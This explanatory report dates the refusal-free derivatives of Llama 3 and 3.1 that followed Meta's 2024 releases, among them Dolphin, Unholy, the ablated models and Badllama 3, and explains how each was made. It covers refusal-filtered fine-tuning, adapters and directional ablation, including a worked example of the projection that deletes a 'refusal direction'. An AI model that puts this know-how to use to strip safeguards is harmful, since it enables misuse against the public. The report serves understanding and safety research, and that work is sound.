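# Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 405B: how fast refusal-free versions followed, and what became of Meta's safety layers

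## What did Meta release, and what counts as a refusal-free version?

Llama is a family of large language models, programs that write text by predicting one word fragment after another. Meta, the company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, makes the models and publishes them as open weights. The weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers set during training, and with them and some standard software a person can run the model and change it. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers and let customers send requests to them. In 2024 Meta published two generations, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, after training the chat versions of both to refuse harmful requests. Other people soon released altered versions that seldom refuse, which their makers usually call "uncensored".

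### The two releases

On 18 April 2024, Meta released Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (8B and 70B) and said that its largest models, with over 400 billion, were still in training (Meta, 2024, *Introducing Meta Llama 3*). Each size came as a base model and an instruct model. On 23 July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1, which included new 8B and 70B models and one with 405 billion parameters, again in both forms, bringing the total to ten models. The April models could take in about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time and Meta meant them for use in English, while the July models could take in 128,000 tokens and supported eight languages.

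A base model is the product of pre-training, the long and expensive stage in which a model learns to predict the next token, in Llama 3's case across about 15 trillion tokens of text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes the result as a model with a rich understanding of language that does not yet follow instructions or behave like an assistant. Given a question, a base model may produce an answer, a list of further questions, or the rest of an imagined web page. An instruct model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. People who refer to Llama 3 as a chatbot usually mean the instruct model.

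Meta called the 405B "the first frontier-level open source AI model". "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable current models. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) based the claim on more than 150 benchmark datasets and on comparisons by human judges, in which Meta found the model competitive with OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training the 405B took almost fifty times as much computing power as training the largest Llama 2 model.

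Meta's own tests are weak evidence for its claim that Llama 3.1 405B was "frontier-level", but outsiders mostly agreed. The programmer Simon Willison's *Introducing Llama 3.1* put the model in the GPT-4 class, and Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* judged it roughly on par with its rivals from OpenAI and Google. *Llama 3.1-405B*, from the research institute Epoch AI, ranks it on an index that combines many benchmarks. At release it was second among the 67 models tracked, level with an OpenAI model from May 2024 and two points behind an Anthropic model from June. "Frontier-level" was a fair description in the summer of 2024 but stopped being one fairly quickly, and by June 2026 the model had dropped to 169th of 248.

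In April, while the 400B model was still in training, Meta (2024) wrote in *Our responsible approach to Meta AI and Meta Llama 3* that any final decision on "when, whether, and how to open source" it would wait for safety evaluations. If Meta's claim about the model's capability was right, the July release was the first to make the weights of a model at this level public, including the refusals trained into them.

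### How Meta trained its models to refuse

Post-training turns a base model into an instruct model, and Meta did it in six rounds for Llama 3.1. In each round, human annotators compared answers from different models and marked which they preferred and how strongly. Meta trained a separate reward model to predict those preferences. The current chat model then generated between ten and thirty answers to a prompt, and the reward model scored them. The best answer became a training example for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model more likely to produce similar answers. Meta then applied direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt to make the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less so. The April models went through much the same process, plus an older reinforcement-learning method.

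Meta used this same process to train the model to refuse, but with different examples. It collected "adversarial" prompts, which ask for something harmful, and paired them with safe responses, many of which decline the request. It also collected "borderline" prompts, which resemble the harmful ones but deserve a proper answer. Meta's example was that the model should tell someone how to kill a computer program but not how to kill a neighbour. Vendors' staff wrote most of the examples, and software generated more. Meta also had a guideline for the tone of refusals. It used both kinds of prompt in the preference stage as well.

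A refusal is a learned response. When a request resembles the harmful examples used in training, the words of a polite refusal become the most probable continuation. The weights contain no list of forbidden topics and no separate component that checks a request before the rest of the model runs. Refusal training also does not aim to delete what the base model learned. Meta did filter the pre-training text, removing known adult sites and websites that ranked as harmful under its standards, but the model learned from the remaining text before it was trained to refuse.

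Meta planned 1.2 million pre-training steps for the 405B, while supervised fine-tuning of its largest models took between 8,500 and 9,000. Steps in the two stages differ in size, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it does show that all of instruction training, including training to refuse, is a small adjustment made late in the process. Experiments are needed to establish whether that adjustment is also fragile.

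### Why Meta could not take a model back

Anyone with the weights can continue training the model, as Meta did. Hugging Face runs the website where most makers of open-weight models post their files. When Llama 3 came out, the company's *Welcome Llama 3* showed that readers could fine-tune the 8B model on ordinary conversations in about four hours with a single graphics processor. The example didn't involve refusals, but they are stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and general knowledge, so further training can change them too.

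Meta intended much of this. In April it offered the base model to developers whose uses "would benefit from custom policies". Its July announcement promised that developers could "fully customize" the models and run them anywhere, even on a laptop, without sharing data with Meta. That month, Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) also described letting developers customise the safety of their own systems. A hospital that wants frank answers about overdoses, or a novelist with a violent plot, can reasonably object when a model refuses. Meta's terms of use forbid many other purposes, but people with those purposes can modify the models just as freely.

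A company that keeps its model on its own servers can respond to a problem by retraining the model, filtering traffic or closing an account, and the change applies from the next request. A publisher cannot do this to a copy that someone has downloaded. Meta's model card for Llama 3 8B calls it "a static model" and says that improved tuned versions will follow, but those are new files, and people can keep using the old one. Meta's licence lets holders copy, modify and redistribute the model. It requires anyone who breaks the terms to delete their copies, but Meta cannot delete those copies remotely. The download page asks for contact details, which show Meta who took the file from that page but not where it went next.

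### What "refusal-free" means

In this report, a refusal-free version is a derivative of Llama 3 or Llama 3.1 made to seldom refuse requests, including those that Meta's instruct model usually turns down. This definition excludes the untouched base model, which has had no refusal training but isn't a usable assistant. It also excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick an unaltered model into answering, because a refusal-free version answers plain requests without a trick.

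No organization has set a number for "seldom" in that definition, and Meta's measurements show why a sharp line is hard to draw. The Llama Team tracked the violation rate, which is how often a model gives an answer that breaks the safety policy, and the false refusal rate, which is how often it refuses a harmless prompt. Lowering one tends to raise the other. The team observed that a model that always refuses is perfectly safe but helps no one, so the developer has to choose a point in between. After complaints that Llama 2 refused innocent questions, Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse fewer of them.

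Even the original instruct models did not refuse consistently. In a test of malicious requests to run code, the 405B complied 10.4% of the time and the 70B 3.8%. The team found that safety training in English did not readily carry over to other languages, and that the 8B needed a larger share of safety examples than the 70B to reach a similar standard. How often the original models refuse therefore depends on their size, the language and the subject. An altered copy may answer freely about drugs but still decline to write about child abuse. If its maker calls it uncensored anyway, the word is the maker's own description rather than a test result.

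The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model tries to answer. It is useful only when compared with the unaltered instruct model's rate on the same requests, since a derivative that answers 60% of them has changed much more if the original answered 5% than if it answered 40%. A confident but useless answer to a dangerous question counts the same as a correct one, so competence has to be tested separately.

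### Three ways to count the days

There are at least three honest ways to count how long the refusals lasted, and each gives a different number of days.

One way to measure how soon a refusal-free version followed is to count the time until somebody trained a refusal-free chat model from the base model. The maker starts with the model as it was before Meta trained it to refuse, and teaches it to hold a conversation using examples that contain no refusals. Outsiders with no interest in uncensored models also train chat models from the base model. *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 405B* documents how the research institute Ai2 did this with the largest base model, using a supervised stage, a preference stage and a final stage of its own. This measure shows how soon people could have an uncensored assistant with Llama's knowledge, but it doesn't test Meta's safety training, because the base model never had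 that training.

The relevant date for such a test is when someone first removed refusals from Meta's own instruct model. Whoever does this starts with all of Meta's tuning, which for the April models drew on more than 10 million human-annotated examples, and tries to remove one behaviour while keeping the rest. This date bears most directly on the claim that Meta had made its models safe to publish. There is no reason to expect it to fall before or after the date for the base model, since different people worked on each with different methods.

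The remaining way is to measure the time until the first refusal-free copy that runs on ordinary hardware. The sensible standard here is a single consumer graphics card or a good desktop computer, not a rented server.

*(Correction: the paragraph above slips into the first person and should be replaced by this one.)* The remaining way is to count to the first refusal-free copy that runs on ordinary hardware, meaning a single consumer graphics card or a good desktop computer. This date says when the thing came within reach of people without a server budget. It can never be earlier than the first refusal-free version of the same model, and how much later it falls depends mostly on size. At the usual 16 bits per parameter the weights take two bytes each. A quantized copy stores them at lower precision, which saves memory at some cost in quality. Simple multiplication gives the room that the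 weights alone need:

| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 70B | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| 405B | 810 GB | 405 GB | about 203 GB |

In practice, a running model needs somewhat more memory. Hugging Face put the 8B instruct model at about 16 GB uncompressed, which fits on a high-end gaming card, and about 7 GB in 4-bit form. The hardware date for the 8B can therefore be the same day as the refusal-free version.

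The 70B model is a borderline case for ordinary hardware. Willison had run a model of that size on a laptop-class Apple chip with 64 GB of memory, and a model page on Hugging Face describes an $8,000 Apple desktop that generates 14 tokens a second from a compressed copy, a comfortable reading speed. Whether an $8,000 desktop is ordinary is debatable, and the number of days depends on the answer.

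In its 16-bit form, Llama 3.1 405B did not fit on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors, so the Llama Team split it across sixteen in two machines. Meta's 8-bit version fit on one server, but the company still acknowledged that a model of this scale is challenging for the average developer. A refusal-free 405B could therefore exist long before many people could run one at home.

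## How soon did refusal-free versions of Llama 3 8B and 70B appear?

On 19 April 2024, the day after Meta released Llama 3, somebody posted an 8B model with "Uncensored" in its name. A more convincing 8B was online by 21 April and a 70B by 24 April, both built from Meta's base models. Removing the refusals from Meta's own 70B instruct model without degrading it took longer, 20 days according to *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024).

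### The timeline

Day 0 in the table is the release date in Meta's licence. The other dates come from less formal records. The best evidence of when files were uploaded is the commit history on Hugging Face, the dated log of changes to each model's repository, or online folder. Some dates come from listings such as Featherless' *Dolphin 2.9 Llama 3 8b Overview* (2024), a catalogue page from a company that runs open-weight models for its customers. A few come from what a model's maker or a researcher wrote.

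Some makers trained the model further on conversations from which they had deleted the refusals, a method called refusal-filtered fine-tuning. Others used directional ablation, which hobbyists call "abliteration". It edits the weights so that the model can no longer represent the internal direction linked to refusing.

| Day | Date (2024) | Version | Started from | Method | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
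| 0 | 18 April | Meta's Llama 3 8B and 70B | – | – | Meta's licence |
| 1 | 19 April | DevsDoCode's "Uncensored" 8B | base | adapter | commit history |
| 2 | 20 April | Unholy 8B | instruct | further training | listing |
| 2 to 3 | 20–21 April | Dolphin 2.9 8B | base | refusal-filtered fine-tuning | listing (20 April), commit histories (21 April) |
| 6 | 24 April | Dolphin 2.9 70B | base | refusal-filtered fine-tuning | commit history, dated correction |
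| 13 | 1 May | hjhj3168's 8B | instruct | directional ablation | list of models on Hugging Face |
| 14 | 2 May | Undi95's 8B and 70B (kept private) | instruct | directional ablation | maker's post |
| 14 | 2 May | Unholy 8B, edited | instruct | further training, then directional ablation | commit history |
| 16 | 4 May | Unholy 8B, trained again and edited | instruct | further training, then directional ablation | commit history |
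| 20 | 8 May | failspy's 70B | instruct | directional ablation | Volkov's count |
| 34 | 22 May | Dolphin 2.9.1 70B | base | refusal-filtered fine-tuning | listing, commit history |
| 74 | 1 July | Badllama 3, 8B and 70B | instruct | adapters, directional ablation | date of Volkov's paper |

### The 8B: one day, two days or three

The day-1 entry is weak. DevsDoCode uploaded a trained model, *LLama-3-8b-Uncensored-4bit*, on 19 April, uploaded it again the same day and rewrote the description more than a dozen times. Hobbyists were already looking for such a model. In *Llama 3 coping mechanisms*, a Hugging Face thread opened by Lewdiculous (2024), one of them found that DevsDoCode's main release contained only an adapter, not a complete set of weights. This user merged the adapter into the base model and asked about illegal drugs. The model explained why drugs are bad for you, which drew the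 reply "Useless like that".

This version started from the base model, so the lecture can't be left over from Meta's refusal training. It probably came from the conversations the maker used for training, or from web text in which other chatbots decline requests. The model's refusal-free label was mostly inaccurate.

Dolphin 2.9 8B has a better claim. Eric Hartford, Lucas Atkins and Fernando Fernandes made it and published it under the name Cognitive Computations. The two-day figure for Llama 3 comes from the 20 April date that Featherless gives for its repository. But according to the model's card, *Dolphin 2.9 Llama 3 8b*, training took 2.5 days on eight Nvidia L40S processors. Training that began on 18 April would have ended between noon on 20 April and noon on 21 April, so a 20 April release leaves almost no time for preparation beforehand or uploading afterwards.

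The commit histories fit 21 April better. That day, Hartford added the licence file to Cognitive Computations' *dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b*, and 3thn posted a compressed copy in *dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b-GGUF*, which nobody could have made before the weights existed. The simplest reading is that the team opened the repository on 20 April and the finished weights followed within a day. The folder Cognitive Computations uploaded is marked with training step 6105, the last step in the card's log, so the public files came from the end of the logged run.

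Day 3 is slightly uncertain. The Hugging Face profile of 3thn lists Crusoe Cloud, which provided the processors, among its organisations, so 3thn could have had the files before the public did. Day 3 is still the date to use for a working Dolphin 8B, and day 2 for its repository.

Day 3 is also the date for ordinary hardware, since the same account posted 4-bit and 8-bit copies on 21 April.

Unlike those two models, Unholy 8B is a test of Meta's safety training, because its maker, Undi95, started from the instruct model. Featherless' *Llama 3 Unholy 8B* (2024) dates it to 20 April. If that date is right, someone was publicly training away Meta's refusals within two days of Llama 3's release. But on the model's card, Undi95 called it "basic uncensoring" and warned that users might still meet refusals.

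Users disagreed about how well the early versions worked. In one Hugging Face discussion, a user complained that even a model trained on Unholy's data moralised and refused far more than uncensored versions of Mistral, a rival open-weight family. Another user, who had given the model a persona, said it refused nothing. Nobody in the thread ran a standard test, so it doesn't show who was right, but a model that answers freely only with a particular setup doesn't meet the standard of "seldom refuses".

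More 8B versions followed within two weeks. Featherless' *Llama 3 8B Lexi Uncensored* (2024) dates another derivative of the instruct model to 23 April, and Featherless' *llama3 8b chat uncensored* (2024) dates one trained on unfiltered conversations to 30 April.

### The 70B in six days

The evidence is firmer for Dolphin 2.9 70B. On 24 April, rombodawg proposed a one-line correction to a typing error in the model's repository, in *Fix name from 8b to 70b*, and Hartford accepted it the next day. Hugging Face marks Hartford, but not rombodawg, as a member of Cognitive Computations in that exchange, so an outsider could evidently see the repository by day 6. Also on 24 April, 3thn opened a repository for a compressed copy, *dolphin-2.9-llama3-70b-8bit*, and finished the upload on 25 April.

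Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 2.9 Llama 3 70b* again puts the training at 2.5 days, but on eight H100s, a faster Nvidia processor. If so, the team must have started by midday on 22 April, soon after releasing the 8B. However, the card contradicts itself about the method. One sentence describes a less resource-intensive adapter method, while another describes training that changes every parameter, and both cannot be true of the same run. The sentence about every parameter also appears word for word in the 8B card. Together with the leftover "8b" that rombodawg corrected, this suggests that the team copied the old card and missed a line. The 2.5-day figure appears in both cards too, which is a reason not to rely on it heavily.

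Compressed copies of the 70B that could run on some home computers appeared the same day. The Hugging Face profile of 3thn shows 2-bit and 4-bit copies dated 24 April. The 4-bit copy fits on a laptop with 64 GB of memory. The 2-bit copy loses more quality, but its weights need only about 18 GB and fit on one high-end gaming card.

This first 70B had flaws unrelated to refusals. Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 2.9.1 Llama 3 70b* reports that the earlier model relied too heavily on its system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before a conversation. It sometimes kept talking about the prompt, and sometimes gave answers that were too short. The team blamed two sets of training conversations, removed them and retrained the model. Featherless' *Dolphin 2.9.1 Llama 3 70b Overview* (2024) dates the replacement to 22 May, and mradermacher was uploading compressed copies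 that day as *dolphin-2.9.1-llama-3-70b-GGUF*.

### The first edited instruct models

People who followed a research post on directional ablation made the edited models, which began to appear around the start of May. The earliest with a date is an 8B by hjhj3168, *Llama-3-8b-Orthogonalized-exl2*. A Hugging Face list of models shows it as last updated on 1 May, so it may have been uploaded earlier. Its whole description is "for research purposes only".

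A day later, on day 14, Undi95 (2024) reported having edited Meta's 8B and 70B instruct models in the same way. This is the earliest dated attempt to remove refusals from the 70B instruct model. After several tests, Undi95 found both models "not uncensored enough" and kept them private. Editing the 70B required a machine with three data-centre processors, and according to its log, some refusals disappeared while others stayed.

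Undi95 got better results with the 8B by combining the two approaches. On 2 May, Undi95 published *Llama3-Unholy-8B-OAS*, made by applying the edit to Unholy, which had already been trained further. According to Undi95, this version did not have the problem. *Unholy-8B-DPO-OAS* followed on 4 May, with an additional round of training before the edit.

Other early attempts also fell short. Hugging Face's *Llama 3 8B Instruct no refusal* still declined some requests related to violence, according to its maker, who suspected that only full fine-tuning would remove the rest. The page for another edited 8B on Hugging Face is headed "early testing shows refusals still, needs more examples". The same group later got down to two refusals in 128 tests and put that score in the model's name, Hugging Face's *meta llama 3 8b instruct hf ortho baukit 2fail 128total*. These three pages are undated, so they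 cannot go into the table, but they show that the method took some trial and error.

### Why Palisade's 20 days and Dolphin's two are both right

Dmitrii Volkov works at Palisade Research, a group that studies how people could misuse AI systems. In his paper, he argues that the few open-weight models with safety training get freely available jailbreaks within days. Volkov uses "jailbreak" to mean an altered model, though most people use it to mean a trick prompt. He gives the example of Llama 3 70B, which had a high-quality jailbreak 20 days after its release. In a footnote, he identifies this jailbreak as an edited version of Meta's 70B instruct model by an account named failspy. Volkov gives no calendar date, but 20 days after the 18 April release is 8 May.

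Dolphin 70B, an uncensored assistant made from Meta's 70B base model, came out on day 6. It took 20 days to get a good version of Meta's own 70B assistant with its refusals removed and the rest of its training in place. The 20 days measure how long Meta's safety training lasted, while the six days measure how soon the public could have a 70B model that seldom refused. Dolphin 8B's two days are not comparable with the 20 because the model is about a ninth of the size, it started from the base model, and the two days run to the opening of a repository rather than to a model of tested quality.

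Volkov's claim depends heavily on "high-quality", which he doesn't define. Without that word, and without the requirement that the model be public, Undi95's private 70B would move the date to 2 May. A strict standard would also rule out Dolphin's first 70B, since its makers were dissatisfied enough to retrain it. The replacement came out on day 34, two weeks after the edited instruct model, so which of the two routes came first depends on how good the result has to be.

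Computing time doesn't explain the 20 days. Volkov removed the refusals from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes on one processor, for less than $2.50, with fine-tuning methods that were already standard. The fastest methods he tried took 30 minutes for the 70B and one minute for the 8B. The Dolphin team finished first even though it spent 2.5 days on the 8B alone, using eight processors (480 processor-hours).

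Volkov had advantages that a hobbyist in April lacked. *Badllama 3* was the third paper in a series, and he already had training examples from the first two. Even so, his result suggests that the 20 days are a poor measure of how hard the refusals were to remove, because someone with his materials could have altered the 70B model within hours of its release. The 20 days include the time somebody took to become interested, learn a new technique, get it right and decide to publish.

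### What the dates rest on

Commit histories support the dates for DevsDoCode's 8B, both Dolphin 2.9 models, the edited Unholy models and Dolphin 2.9.1. A commit shows the day a file reached the repository, but the public may have seen it later, because a maker can keep a repository private, as Undi95 did. The dates for Unholy's first version and the Lexi model come only from listings.

Listing dates can be too early or too late. Dolphin 8B's is a day earlier than the first good evidence of finished weights. For DevsDoCode's model, Featherless' *LLama 3 8b Uncensored* (2024) gives 25 April, although hobbyists were discussing the model on 19 April. The later date matches a new upload in the maker's commit history, which the catalogue may have recorded instead. Unholy's date of 20 April could therefore be off by several days. An undated message in the thread of 19 and 20 April gives that date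 some support, because it shows that somebody was already building a new model on top of Unholy.

Some of the evidence is missing or hard to trace. Cognitive Computations' repositories later moved to an account named "dphn", so discussions from April 2024 and today's catalogues use different names for the same model. Lewdiculous opened the thread about the first uncensored models to replace a lost discussion, which may have held the earliest user reports. The group Edgerunners explained on its organisation page that it moves failed or superseded models to a separate archive. The heading about remaining refusals comes from a model in that archive. hjhj3168 published only a compressed copy of the first dated edited model, so the full-precision original is missing too, and the file list shows ages such as "3 months ago" instead of dates.

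Deleted models leave no date, so an earlier version of any entry may have existed, and each figure in the table is the latest day by which that kind of model was available. Failed models are also more likely to disappear than successful ones, because people have little reason to keep them. This makes removing refusals look easier than it was for the people who tried it in the first three weeks.

### Who made them, and why

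The Dolphin team was the best equipped of the makers. Crusoe Cloud sponsored both of its models by providing the processors, and the team thanks the company on the model cards. Most of the other makers were individuals using account names, and their pages have little information about them.

On the Dolphin 8B model card, Hartford explained that he had filtered the training data "to remove alignment and bias", which makes the model more compliant. He warned that it would comply even with unethical requests, and advised anyone offering it as a service to add their own "alignment layer" first. He also said that users are responsible for what the model writes, and referred readers to an essay on his blog for the fuller argument. Part of the training data came from OpenAI's GPT-4, which had itself been trained to refuse some requests, so its answers would have taught Dolphin to refuse unless somebody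 removed the refusals.

Hartford's position, in effect, is that whoever deploys a model should decide what it refuses. Meta similarly recommended the base model to developers who wanted custom policies. This is reasonable for a business with customers and a reputation to protect, but someone who runs Dolphin alone at home has no service to protect and no reason to add a safety layer. Hartford advised users to add one but did not require it, and Lexi's maker gave the same advice. Hartford did limit his permission to uses that Meta's licence allows.

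The other makers mostly wanted to see whether it could be done, or wanted a model for fiction and role-play. Undi95 tagged Unholy as not suitable for all audiences, disclaimed responsibility for its use, and tried the editing method because it "was something new". Several people in Lewdiculous's thread cared at least as much about how a model punctuates dialogue as about what it would refuse. Edgerunners said its edited models were purely for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. The user who complained about Unholy said that none of the test prompts was even R-rated and that Llama 3's lectures about them were intolerable.

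The uploaders also handled licensing informally. Dolphin kept Meta's licence. DevsDoCode put the permissive Apache 2.0 label on a derivative of Meta's weights, Undi95 chose a non-commercial Creative Commons licence for Unholy, and hjhj3168 did not name a licence.

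## Which removal methods came first, and why do they work?

The Dolphin team made the first working refusal-free Llama 3. It had no refusal training to remove because it started from a base model, which Meta had never trained to refuse. Directional ablation, which edits the instruct model, followed about ten days later. The earliest firm date for adapters trained on top of the instruct model is July, when Volkov's paper appeared.

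Of the methods used on Llama 3, only directional ablation was new in spring 2024. Researchers had used adapters to undo Llama 2's safety training in 2023, and hobbyists had filtered refusals out of training data for earlier models.

### A base model needs no removal

Developers can make an assistant that answers everything by skipping the instruct model and redoing the instruction training from the base model. They collect example conversations, delete those in which the assistant declines or lectures, and train on the rest. The model learns to recognise a question, answer it and stop. Because the examples contain no refusals, the training doesn't teach the model to refuse.

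*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, uses the term "de-aligned" for training on data with the refusals filtered out. It distinguishes this from "toxic" training, in which the maker adds harmful examples to make the model better at producing such material. Filtering alone teaches the model nothing new about weapons or drugs, so what the finished model can say about them comes mostly from Meta's pre-training text.

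Base models sometimes refuse without any refusal training, so Lin and colleagues go too far in saying that a model trained on filtered data answers every question. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat versions 90%, while both refused about 3% of harmless requests. None of the three was a Llama 3 model, so the 48% can't be applied to Llama 3, but the result undermines the idea that a base model has no concept of refusing.

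One possible cause is that web text collected since late 2022 contains ChatGPT output, including refusals, and a model trained to predict that text learns to predict the refusals too. This can't be the whole explanation, because one of the three models, the original LLaMA 7B, still refused about half of the requests even though almost all of its pre-training text predates ChatGPT. Its refusals were short and blunt, without the moralising of its chat version, and some were claims not to understand.

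How often a base model refuses also depends heavily on the text around the request. In a reply to a reader who doubted that these were true base models, the researchers reported testing Pythia, an older open model. It refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain question-and-answer format. When an introduction described a polite AI assistant, it refused all of them, although many of those refusals were also claims of incompetence. A base model continues the document it is given, and documents about polite AI assistants often show the assistant declining a request.

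The maker of a refusal-free version therefore has to overcome a mild tendency to refuse, as well as leave refusals out of the training data. Training on thousands of examples in which the assistant answers directly is usually enough to overcome that tendency.

Meta's refusal training protected only the instruct model. Dolphin would have come out on the same day even if those refusals had been impossible to remove. Withholding the base model would have prevented this, but it would also have shut out Ai2 and everyone else who uses a base model to train their own assistant for reasons unrelated to refusals.

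This route requires the maker to redo all of the instruction training without the millions of human-annotated examples that Meta used. The result is a different assistant and often a rougher one, as the faults in Dolphin's first 70B showed. Someone who wanted Meta's own assistant without the refusals needed another method.

### How a model represents refusal

That method came out of an attempt to understand refusals. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusing depends largely on one direction in a model's activations. This held in all 13 open chat models they tested, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The paper appeared in June, but the researchers' forum post previewing it, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, was online by 28 April, three days before the first dated edit of a Llama 3 model.

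The researchers first looked for a refusal circuit, the set of components inside the model that together produce a refusal. They found a rough outline of one but learned little from it, so they studied the signals passing between components instead.

A model's weights are fixed once training ends, while its activations are temporary numbers that it computes from those weights as it processes a text. At each token, the model keeps a running list of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer reads the list and adds something to it. Two numbers can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, and several thousand numbers define a point in a space with that many dimensions. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to directions in this space. The further a point lies in a concept's direction, the more strongly that concept is present.

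The researchers hypothesized that refusal depends on a single intermediate signal, roughly "should refuse". Requests about explosives, fraud and harassment have little in common as text, but under this hypothesis they all produce that signal, which triggers the refusal. If so, removing the signal should stop the model from refusing, and adding it artificially should make the model refuse innocent requests.

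### Finding the direction and deleting it

To find the direction, the researchers ran a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, recorded the activations, averaged each set, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Averaging cancels most of what is specific to individual requests, such as their topic or length, and subtracting cancels what the two sets share. The result, called the difference of means, is mainly the difference between requests the model would refuse and requests it would answer.

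Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers, averaging (−3, 4) on harmless prompts and (1, 7) on harmful ones. Subtracting the first average from the second gives (4, 3), which has length 5 because 4² + 3² = 25. Dividing by 5 gives the refusal direction in this example, r = (0.8, 0.6), which points the same way but has length 1.

The next step is to measure how much of the direction any given activation x contains. Multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results gives that amount, written x · r. To delete the direction, one subtracts exactly that amount of it:

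x′ = x − (x · r) r

For a harmful request at (2, 14), the amount is 2 × 0.8 + 14 × 0.6 = 10. Subtracting 10r, which is (8, 6), leaves (−6, 8). This operation is called a projection. The table shows the results for two harmful requests and a harmless one.

| Request | Activation before | Amount of refusal direction | Activation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, topic A | (2, 14) | 10 | (−6, 8) |
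| Harmless, topic A | (−6, 8) | 0 | (−6, 8) |
| Harmful, topic B | (1, 7) | 5 | (−3, 4) |

The deletion moves the harmful request on topic A to the same point as the harmless one, which stays where it was, so the later layers must treat the two the same way. The request on topic B is still somewhere else, so the model can still tell the topics apart. In a real model the separation is less tidy, but the deletion flattens only one of thousands of dimensions. This is the basic reason a model can lose its refusals and keep nearly everything else.

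The deletion described so far happens while the model is running. Arditi and colleagues showed that changing the weights can make it permanent. Each layer adds to the residual stream by multiplying its inputs by a table of weights, so its output is always a mixture of the table's columns. Subtracting each column's share of r, using the same formula, leaves no r in any mixture of the columns. The edited model is stored as an ordinary model file that needs no special software, and it gives the same results as the original with the deletion switched on.

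### What the tests showed

The forum post describes a test for each half of the hypothesis. To test deleting the direction, the researchers gave each model 100 harmful instructions, both with the direction and without it. The instructions came from a public benchmark that covers ten categories, including fraud, malware and physical harm. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and used Llama Guard 2, Meta's own guard model, to judge whether the answers were unsafe. Without the direction, models of various families and sizes refused far less often and gave unsafe answers.

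When the researchers added the direction to the activations while the models processed 128 harmless instructions, the models began to refuse them. Google's Gemma 7B declined to list five books about machine learning because such a list "would be unethical and potentially harmful". Asked why gamification matters in education, it warned that gamification can be addictive. Severe damage could stop any model from refusing, since a refusal is a fairly well-formed piece of text, but it doesn't explain these new refusals as easily.

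The second test is persuasive because the researchers chose the direction only for its success in stopping refusals. They did not check whether it could cause them, so the test could have failed. Deleting the direction shows that refusals need it, and adding it shows that it is enough to cause a refusal when the rest of the model is in its normal state.

The evidence doesn't establish what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues called it the "refusal direction" for convenience and allowed that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no human name. They also could not explain how the model computes it from a request or how it leads to the words of a refusal, but removing refusals doesn't require knowing either.

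### Why ablation suited a 70B model

At each step of ordinary fine-tuning, the model produces an output, and the software measures the error and works backwards through every layer to calculate how each weight should change. It has to keep these calculations, and usually a record of earlier ones, in memory alongside the weights. Volkov cites a figure of more than 780 GB of graphics memory for training a 65-billion-parameter Llama this way, about six times the 130 GB that the weights take up at 16 bits.

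Ablation skips the backward calculation. The maker runs the model as any user would, reads its activations, and then does some subtraction on the weights. The 70B still has to fit in memory, but a machine that can run the full model can also edit it.

Computing a difference of means also takes less data than fine-tuning because it requires only questions. Fine-tuning an instruct model to comply requires example answers too, which a person or another model has to write. Volkov used thousands of question-and-answer pairs. Since the edited model isn't taught new answers, it keeps Meta's style and abilities, which were the reason to start from the instruct model.

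The method requires choosing settings, and a bad choice gives a model that still refuses or has lost some of its ability. Volkov notes that a search over these settings is the only optimisation required. The hobbyists probably spent their time on that search in early May, when Undi95 had working edits of both sizes but judged them not good enough to publish.

The researchers considered whether to publish at all. They argued in the forum post that the technique introduced no new risk, because people could already fine-tune safety training away cheaply and the base models of every chat model they studied were public. This holds up for the existence of refusal-free Llama 3 models, since Dolphin's 8B and 70B were both out before the first dated edit. The argument is weaker for Meta's 70B instruct model, because the first good public refusal-free version came from this technique less than two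 weeks after the post.

### One direction or several?

Later studies have complicated the paper's claim that a single direction mediates refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation instead of averaging to search for refusal directions in models that included Llama 3 8B. They found many directions that stop refusals when deleted, cause them when added, and leave harmless answers alone. In some models these formed whole cones, meaning that every direction between a few basic ones qualified.

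Many directions close together might still be one mechanism measured imprecisely, so Wollschläger and colleagues looked for directions that work independently of one another. A right angle between two directions doesn't guarantee independence, because later layers compute new signals from earlier ones, and deleting one direction can change how strongly the other appears in those layers. The researchers therefore required that deleting either direction leave the other unchanged throughout the model, and they still found several that control refusal.

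Several refusal directions make the mechanism more complex, but they don't make refusals harder to remove. If deleting any one of the directions is enough to stop a refusal, each additional direction gives another way to remove it. Deleting the optimised directions also did less unintended damage than deleting the difference of means, with about 40% less loss on a test of truthfulness. The difference of means seems to capture something besides refusal, which is deleted too.

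Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* whether a model does the same thing internally when it declines to help with a crime as when it says it has no body or that a question is missing information. They computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of non-compliance. On Gemma 2 9B, the angle between two of these directions was typically about 53 to 66 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6), so they are related but clearly distinct.

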